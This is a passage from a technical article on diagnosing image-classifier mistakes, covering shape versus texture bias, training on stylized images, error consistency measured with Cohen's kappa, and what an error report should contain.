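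The experiment used the test photographs both to calculate the gradients and to score the repairs. This could only have favoured the flagged layers, so it doesn't weaken the negative result. It matters more for the two remaining findings, because Pasichnyk noticed them after seeing the scores of all 35 sets on one collection of photographs. They would need to be confirmed on new photographs and other networks. The practical effect is small in any case, since even the best set raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points.

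### Taking the texture away during training

Changing the training images is a more direct way to test a visual explanation. Geirhos and colleagues had attributed the behaviour of CNNs to a preference for texture, so they built a training set called Stylized-ImageNet, in which texture carries almost no information about the class. They redrew every ImageNet photograph once in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434.

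The iterative method that they had used for the conflict images would have been too slow for over a million photographs. It would also have meant training and testing on images made in the same way. They used a faster method, called AdaIN, which changes the responses of a network's filters. If $X_i$ is the set of responses of filter $i$ to the photograph, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the new responses are

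$$\hat{X}_i = \hat{\sigma}_i\,\frac{X_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} + \hat{\mu}_i$$

where $\hat{\mu}_i$ and $\hat{\sigma}_i$ come from the painting. The pattern of strong and weak responses across the picture stays the same, which preserves the layout, while their average and spread now match the painting. Another network then converts the responses back into an image.

To check that the redrawn images could no longer be classified by texture, the researchers trained BagNets on them. The BagNet limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches had a top-5 accuracy of 10.0% on the redrawn images, compared with 70.0% on ordinary photographs. On the redrawn images, the BagNet with 33-by-33-pixel patches reached 48.9%, and a ResNet-50, which can use the whole image, reached 79.0%. Redrawing therefore removes most of the fine texture but leaves a good deal of local shape.

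The table compares four versions of ResNet-50: the ordinary network, one trained only on redrawn images, which had a shape bias of 81%, and two trained on both ordinary and redrawn images. The detection score measures how well a system built on the network finds objects in another dataset (higher is better). The corruption error measures mistakes on images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and frost, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100 (lower is better).

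| Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet | Detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Redrawn | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The last two rows show improvements, and Geirhos and colleagues concluded that using shape more makes networks more accurate and more robust. But the network trained only on redrawn images, which has by far the strongest preference for shape, did no better than the ordinary network on detection and slightly worse on corrupted images. It handled noise better but blur, changes in brightness and JPEG compression worse. Training on both kinds of image gave the lowest corruption error in the table, yet Kim and colleagues measured a shape bias of only 37% for a ResNet-50 trained that way.

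Part of the reason is that the network trained on redrawn images also makes more mistakes on undamaged photographs. In the researchers' own tests, which used other distortions, it did better than the ordinary network on almost every distortion except blurring.

For ordinary mistakes, the best result is a rise in accuracy from 76.13% to 76.72%, or about 295 fewer errors out of roughly 11,900 on the 50,000 validation photographs. But the improved network had also trained for longer. It started from a network already trained on ImageNet, then trained for 45 epochs on both redrawn images and ordinary photographs and another 60 on ordinary photographs alone. Without a control network that had the same extra training but no redrawn images, we can't tell how many of the 295 corrections came from weakening the preference for texture.

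### Shape bias without robustness

Redrawing photographs has at least two effects: it makes texture useless for classification and exposes the network to a much greater variety of images. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues tried to separate these effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021).

They trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet classes, using different combinations of ordinary photographs, redrawn photographs and edge maps, which are white outlines on black. An edge map has no surface texture, so it should make a network rely more on shape without adding any variety of style. They also redrew the edge maps in the style of paintings, and in one version blended these with the original photographs in equal parts. Nearly all the networks were trained in a second stage on data that included ordinary photographs, and all the networks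 reached about 87% accuracy on undamaged images.

The next table gives the number of shape and texture answers on 100 conflict images, the shape bias calculated from them, and the average accuracy on corrupted photographs.

| Main training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
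| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Redrawn edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then redrawn photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Redrawn photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Redrawn edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

The first two rows are the most informative. Training on edge maps more than tripled the shape bias, but accuracy on corrupted photographs fell slightly. The edge-map network also depended more on how the parts of the image were arranged. After a four-by-four shuffle, it classified 28% of the photographs correctly, compared with 67% for the ordinary network. So the training seems to have changed how the network uses shape, but it didn't bring the expected improvement on corrupted photographs.

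All four networks trained on any kind of redrawn image did better on corrupted photographs than the two that weren't. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles makes networks robust and that the higher shape bias is mostly a by-product. Taking styles from other photographs in the dataset worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings. The researchers found broadly the same pattern with 200 classes and with three other network designs.

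They describe the blended network in the last row as having a low shape bias because they count shape answers. By the usual ratio, its shape bias is 63%, lower than the other altered networks' but nearly three times the ordinary network's. The blended network is therefore weaker evidence than the edge-map network that a network can be robust without a shape bias.

The number of shape answers rose from 11 to as many as 62, but the networks made about as many mistakes on undamaged photographs as before. If a preference for texture had caused most of those mistakes, accuracy should have improved. However, the researchers gave edge maps a small weight in the second stage of training partly to keep accuracy from falling, and they didn't report whether the networks misclassified the same photographs as before.

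Another experiment by Mummadi and colleagues suggests what goes wrong on corrupted images. A network's normalisation layers rescale each filter's responses using two learned numbers, a multiplier and an offset. They took the network trained on ordinary photographs, kept all its filters fixed and retrained only these numbers on images with one kind of corruption. Accuracy rose from 43% to 77% on blurred images and from 67% to 81% on images with frost. When they retrained the numbers on redrawn photographs instead, the network gave 130 shape answers on 400 conflict images, up from 63.

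This isn't a practical repair, because the network was trained on the same kind of damage it was tested on. But it must already have had the filters needed to recognise most of the blurred photographs, so a researcher who attributed its mistakes on blurred images to a lack of suitable features would have been wrong. This is another case of Baker and colleagues' latency problem.

### Predicting performance from shape bias

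*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) looked for a general relationship between shape bias and performance by comparing 48 models with the same architecture, ResNet-50, but different ImageNet training. Earlier studies had often compared different architectures, which could affect both shape bias and robustness. Many of the correlations those studies reported disappeared once the architecture was fixed.

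Five of the 48 show why shape bias is a poor guide:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Sketches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 24.1% |
| Modern recipe (TorchVision V2) | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% | 28.4% |
| Strong mixed alterations (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% | 32.6% |
| Strong adversarial training | 72% | 54.5% | 28.8% | 18.6% |
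| Redrawn photographs only | 81% | 60.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |

The network with the lowest shape bias in the table is the most accurate on ordinary photographs. Across all 48 networks, accuracy on images like those in the training set fell as shape bias rose, with no clear exceptions. Accuracy on corrupted images had no consistent relationship with shape bias. A network trained on noisy images had a shape bias of 51%, almost the same as the one trained with mixed alterations, but its accuracy on corrupted photographs was only 44.4%.

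Shape bias was more useful for predicting performance on sketches, cartoons and redrawn photographs. Among networks without adversarial training, it correlated moderately with performance on these images. Gavrikov and Keuper find this unsurprising, because such images lack the textures of ImageNet photographs.

They also tested whether networks could classify photographs reduced to their finest detail, which look like noise to people. Networks with some ability to do this tended to perform better on every type of test except adversarial attacks. This seems to conflict with the view that using fine detail is a fault that training should remove, though the gains levelled off quickly and the researchers suspect that quirks of the datasets may contribute.

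These are correlations, and about a third of the 48 networks come from one family of adversarially trained models with nearly identical settings. The study also measured shape bias with the original conflict images, so it shows that this score is a poor predictor but not whether better use of global shape would help. The anagram score predicted accuracy on noisy images better, but Doshi and colleagues' models differed in architecture, so Gavrikov and Keuper's objection to earlier studies applies to that result too.

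The anagram results also suggest one reason these repairs have fixed fewer errors than hoped. Neither training on redrawn photographs nor adversarial training improved the anagram score much. If the networks never learned to use global shape, the failure to fix more errors is weak evidence on whether poor use of global shape causes them. A failed repair counts against an explanation only when a separate test confirms that the repair changed how the network uses the feature in question.

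### Training that imitates infant vision

A newer approach copies the way human sight develops. Infants start with blurry vision, low sensitivity to contrast and limited colour, and all three improve with age. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* puts networks through the same stages, so fine texture is hardly visible early in training. The paper reports that the trained networks rely on shape more than any previous model, recognise abstract shapes better, and are more resistant to image corruption and adversarial attacks.

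This looks like the success that Geirhos and colleagues predicted, but shape bias and robustness also rose together in the original experiments with redrawn photographs. Gradual changes in blur, contrast and colour add variety to the training images, much as painting styles do. To show that the use of shape is responsible for the greater robustness, researchers would need something like the edge-map experiment, in which shape bias rises without the added variety.

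*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) provides a partial check by testing the parts of its training method separately. One training scheme starts with weak colour, another starts with blurred images, and a third shows scenes that change smoothly over time. Each scheme made the networks more robust to corruption, as did the combination. The third scheme doesn't depend on hiding texture or colour, so at least some of the gains probably have another source.

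An attribution may be easier to check in models that answer questions about images, because a researcher can change the instructions without changing the network. Gavrikov and Keuper cite work on whether such models prefer texture or shape and whether prompts can steer them. To test an attribution with a prompt such as "identify the object by its shape", a researcher would need a control prompt of similar length that doesn't mention shape, since any change in wording can alter the answers. The shape prompt would also have to correct existing mistakes on ordinary photographs, not just change the answers on conflict images.

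### Which explanations predicted a repair

The best-supported prediction is that networks which rely on texture will do badly on images without it, and that training without informative texture will help. The network trained on redrawn photographs recognised 30.1% of sketches, against 24.1% for the standard network, even though it was much worse on ordinary photographs. Its accuracy on sketches was 50% of its accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with 32% for the standard network. Hermann and colleagues also found that accuracy on sketches improved when altered training images raised the shape bias. But shape bias alone isn't enough, since the network with strong adversarial training scored 72% on the conflict test, yet its accuracy on sketches was only 34% of its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

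The prediction fails for ImageNet-A, the photographs whose misclassification Hoak and colleagues attributed to mismatched textures. If reliance on texture were the problem, reducing it should correct many of these mistakes. Gavrikov and Keuper report the following accuracies:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary photographs, second network | 21% | 1.9% |
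| Redrawn photographs only | 81% | 2.4% |
| Strong adversarial training | 72% | 2.1% |
| Modern recipe (TorchVision V2) | 17% | 16.7% |

The first row is a fairer baseline than the usual ResNet-50, whose failures helped determine which photographs went into the test. Training on redrawn photographs gained about half a percentage point over this baseline. The modern recipe gained about 15 points, although it produced a network with a slightly stronger preference for texture. This suggests that a general preference for texture isn't what makes these photographs difficult. Texture could still be a cause, because the modern recipe may have taught the network a wider range of textures for each class.

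The evidence on colour is weaker. Colour jitter lowered the error ratio for unusual colours in the *ImageNet-X* experiments, but a lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors.

None of these repairs tested an explanation of one confusion pair. Pasichnyk's explanation of the deer could be tested by retraining one copy of the network on deer and dogs in random colours and another copy on the same photographs with random blur. Suppose that, on new photographs, the original network calls 60 deer dogs and makes 400 other mistakes (the numbers are invented):

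| Retraining | Deer-to-dog mistakes fixed | New deer-to-dog mistakes | Other mistakes fixed | Other new mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random colours | 33 | 5 | 52 | 50 |
| Random blur | 14 | 12 | 55 | 51 |

Here, random colours remove a net 28 of the 60 deer-to-dog mistakes and random blur removes only 2, while neither has much effect on other mistakes. This result would support colour as the cause, particularly if it recurred in several networks trained from different starting points. If random blur had removed about as many deer-to-dog mistakes, the improvement could have come from giving the network more practice with deer and dogs.

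## What an error profile adds to an accuracy score

An error profile breaks down a model's mistakes by visual factor or error type. The best argument against compiling one is that accuracy already predicts most of it. Across hundreds of models, top-1 accuracy predicts the mix of error types, and overall accuracy predicts accuracy on each visual factor. So someone who only wants to rank models on one dataset may learn little from their profiles, which take far more work to produce than a score.

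That is a fair objection to using profiles for ranking, but the trends describe how many mistakes of each kind a model tends to make, not which photographs it gets wrong or why. Two models could each make 60 fine-grained errors on entirely different photographs. They could also differ in an ability that ordinary photographs hardly test, as did two of the models that Doshi and colleagues tested on visual anagrams.

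### Agreement beyond chance

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency, a measure for comparing models image by image. It starts with the share of images on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong. This share is hard to interpret alone, because two accurate classifiers will both be right on most images, whatever their methods.

The first step is therefore to work out how often they would agree by chance. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their mistakes are independent, they are both right with probability $p_1p_2$ and both wrong with probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. The agreement expected by chance is the sum:

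$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest amount possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement. A kappa of 1 means the classifiers fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means they agree only as often as independent classifiers would.

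Suppose two models each classify 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly (the numbers are invented):

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model A right | 870 | 30 |
| Model A wrong | 30 | 70 |

They agree on 940 photographs, or 94%. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67.

Two independent models as accurate as those in the table would share only about 10 mistakes, and two that never failed on the same photograph would have a kappa of −0.11. Shared mistakes limit how much combining models can help. At least one of the two models in the table is right on 930 photographs, but if they shared no mistakes, at least one would be right on all 1,000.

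Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give a more intuitive reading of kappa for classifiers with equal accuracy. We would see a kappa of 0.67 if model B's results, right or wrong, were copied from model A's on two thirds of the photographs and independent of them on the rest.

### CNNs, people and the effect of unequal accuracy

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied the measure to 16 CNNs trained on ImageNet. They reused the answers of the ten people who had classified the cue-conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes in the 2018 study, and added ordinary photographs that two people had classified in another experiment. For the cue-conflict images, an answer counted as right if it matched the shape.

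| Images | Pairs of CNNs | Pairs of people | CNNs against people |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Cue conflict | 0.62 | 0.33 | Close to zero |
| Line drawings | 0.48 | 0.32 | Close to zero |
| Silhouettes | 0.67 | 0.48 | Higher for more accurate CNNs |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.45 | 0.37 | Lower for more accurate CNNs |

The CNNs agreed with one another even more than people did. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 had the highest consistency of any pair, 0.79, although they differ greatly in depth and in how their layers connect. The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system. On the cue-conflict images, its consistency with people was 0.066, no better than ResNet-50's 0.068, while its consistency with ResNet-50 was 0.71. The researchers concluded that people and CNNs probably use very different strategies.

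The near-zero values are less striking given the difference in accuracy. Two classifiers must disagree on at least $|p_1 - p_2|$ of the images, which limits how high kappa can go. According to the appendix of *Beyond accuracy*, people matched the shape in 77.5% of the cue-conflict images on average, and ResNet-50 in 18%. They could therefore agree on at most 40.5% of the images, compared with 32.4% by chance, so kappa could be at most about 0.12, and the observed 0.068 is more than half of that.

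The same limit affects another result in the appendix. A network with a shape bias of 81% had a consistency with people of 0.195, nearly three times that of a network with a shape bias of 21%. The researchers took this as a sign that networks that use shape make more human-like errors. But a network that gives more shape answers also gets closer to people's accuracy on these images, which raises the highest possible kappa. The limit matters less on ordinary photographs, where people and CNNs had similar accuracies, but that comparison includes only two people, who made few mistakes.

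### Larger tests and their margins of error

A follow-up with 52 models and 90 people, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, covers 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, blurred photographs and noisy ones. These three models show how loosely accuracy and consistency can be related:

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency with people |
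|---|---:|---:|
| Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million images with text | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training | 50.1% | 0.240 |

Noisy Student was the most accurate model but had one of the lower consistency scores. It was much more accurate than people, which again limits its kappa, so the low score doesn't prove that it uses unusual features.

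The objection about accuracy holds for five of the 17 image sets, including silhouettes and sketches, where accuracy predicted consistency with people almost perfectly. People outperformed the models on these sets, so more accurate models were also closer to human accuracy, which probably explains part of the relationship. On the other 12 sets, more accurate models were no more consistent with people.

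Some pairs of models had the same accuracy but different consistency with people. Inception-v3, an older CNN, and MoCoV2, a ResNet-50 that learned its features without labels, were both 57.1% accurate, but their consistency scores were 0.211 and 0.177. That difference may be too small to trust. Klein and colleagues recalculated the results using the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the images, leaving some out and repeating others, to show how much the score varies. People were still clearly more consistent with one another than with the models. But every model's 95% interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the order of models with similar scores is uncertain.

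Error consistency needs many images because most of the information comes from the mistakes. For the two invented models with a kappa of 0.67, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.59 to 0.75 with 1,000 photographs. With 160 images, the number of line drawings in the first study, the interval would be about 0.47 to 0.86. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per classifier, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. If one classifier makes no mistakes, kappa is zero however accurate the other is.

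The images also need to be hard enough, but not so hard that everyone is guessing. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) grouped 65 kinds and strengths of distortion by how much they lowered human accuracy. On moderately difficult images, CNNs failed more like people than vision transformers did. On very difficult ones, the order was reversed. CLIP and similar models did well at both levels, but no model agreed with people as much as people agreed with one another. The comparison of architectures is slightly unclear because the paper lists EfficientNet, a CNN, with the transformers. The models are also several years old, so the results may not apply to the best current ones.

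Newer models can be more accurate than people even on unfamiliar distortions. In *LAION-C* (2025), the best model did far better than the best human participant when stickers or geometric shapes covered part of the image. People were about as accurate as the best models on some other distortions, such as mosaics, and those distortions are better suited to comparing mistakes.

### Failing on the same images for different reasons

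A high kappa shows that two classifiers fail on the same images, but it doesn't show which feature causes the failures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann call similar errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for a similar strategy. They compare this to two sorting algorithms that put a list in the same order by different steps.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues consider two explanations for their own finding that CNNs agreed with people on moderately distorted images. People may also use texture when an image is unclear, or the CNNs may have used texture while people used shape. Both cues were still partly intact in these images and they often go together, so different strategies can lead to the same answers, and the scores are compatible with either explanation.

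Faulty labels can also increase the measured agreement between two models' mistakes. Suppose 40 of the 70 mistakes shared by models A and B come from mislabelled photographs that both models classified correctly. Correcting the labels leaves each model with 60 mistakes, 30 of them shared, and kappa drops from 0.67 to 0.47.

Kappa also ignores which wrong answer the models gave. For example, one system might classify bears as cats while another classifies them as books, as Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*. They propose a second measure, misclassification agreement, which applies Cohen's kappa to the classes chosen for images that both systems got wrong. If models A and B gave the same wrong class for 49 of their 70 shared mistakes, and chance alone would produce 20% agreement, their misclassification agreement would be (0.70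 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 0.63. This is closer to an explanation, because it shows that the models share confusion pairs as well as difficult images. But they could still make the same mistake for different reasons. For example, both could mistake the same bramblings for juncos, one because of the colour and the other because of the head.

Comparing models trained on different images can hint at where shared mistakes come from. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues found that on sketches, the errors of ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different designs but the same training data, had a consistency of 0.74. For the ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on redrawn photographs, the consistency was 0.44. The difference was larger on line drawings (0.68 against 0.10) but small on silhouettes (0.71 against 0.67). The training images therefore seem to matter more than the design, possibly because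 networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts. Identifying a shortcut as texture, colour or something else still requires altering the images.

### What to include in an error report

A report that is meant to guide repairs should let readers check how the researchers got from a list of wrong answers to a visual cause. It needs at least the following:

- The number of real mistakes after checking the labels, including answers that counted as right only because the label was wrong.
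- The number of photographs with each visual factor, next to its error ratio.
- The exact alteration and its strength, such as the grid size of a shuffle or the width of a blur, and how much it damaged other features.
- Intervals for the main figures.
- Whether anyone tested the suspected cause on the misclassified photographs, with a control edit, or only found an association.

The report should also name the dataset, since a network for medical or satellite images may rely on different features.

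Here is an invented report on a classifier tested on 5,000 photographs of birds. The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% intervals.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Disagreements with the original labels | 600 |
| Real mistakes | 400, or 8.0% (7.3% to 8.8%), after removing 220 faulty cases and adding 20 hidden mistakes |
| Unusual colour | 250 photographs, 60 mistakes, error ratio 3.0 (2.3 to 3.7) |
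| Unusual texture | 50 photographs, 14 mistakes, error ratio 3.5 (1.9 to 5.1) |
| Main confusion pair | 40 of 200 bramblings classified as juncos; the other 160 correct |
| Alteration | Breast repainted in the average orange of the correctly classified bramblings, with brightness and pattern unchanged |
| Control | Same area repainted in its original colour, with enough noise to lower accuracy on other birds equally |
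| Mistakes corrected | 18 of 40 with orange, 4 of 40 with the control; difference 35 percentage points (17 to 53) |
| New mistakes | 3 of 160 with each edit |
| Cause tested? | Colour: yes, for this pair. Texture: no |

Texture has the higher error ratio, but its interval is wide and it accounts for only 14 of the 400 mistakes, compared with 60 for colour. The colour edit corrected many more bramblings than the control did, so a lack of orange probably causes much of this confusion. The report contains no evidence that texture caused any particular mistake.

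Suppose a second classifier has the same accuracy, with 400 real mistakes, and classifies the same 40 bramblings as juncos, but the orange paint corrects only 5 of them and the control corrects 4. Adding photographs of dull bramblings to the training set, or varying the colours during training, would make sense for the first model, but there is little reason to expect either to help the second. For that model, the researcher should test the head and the plumage pattern next.
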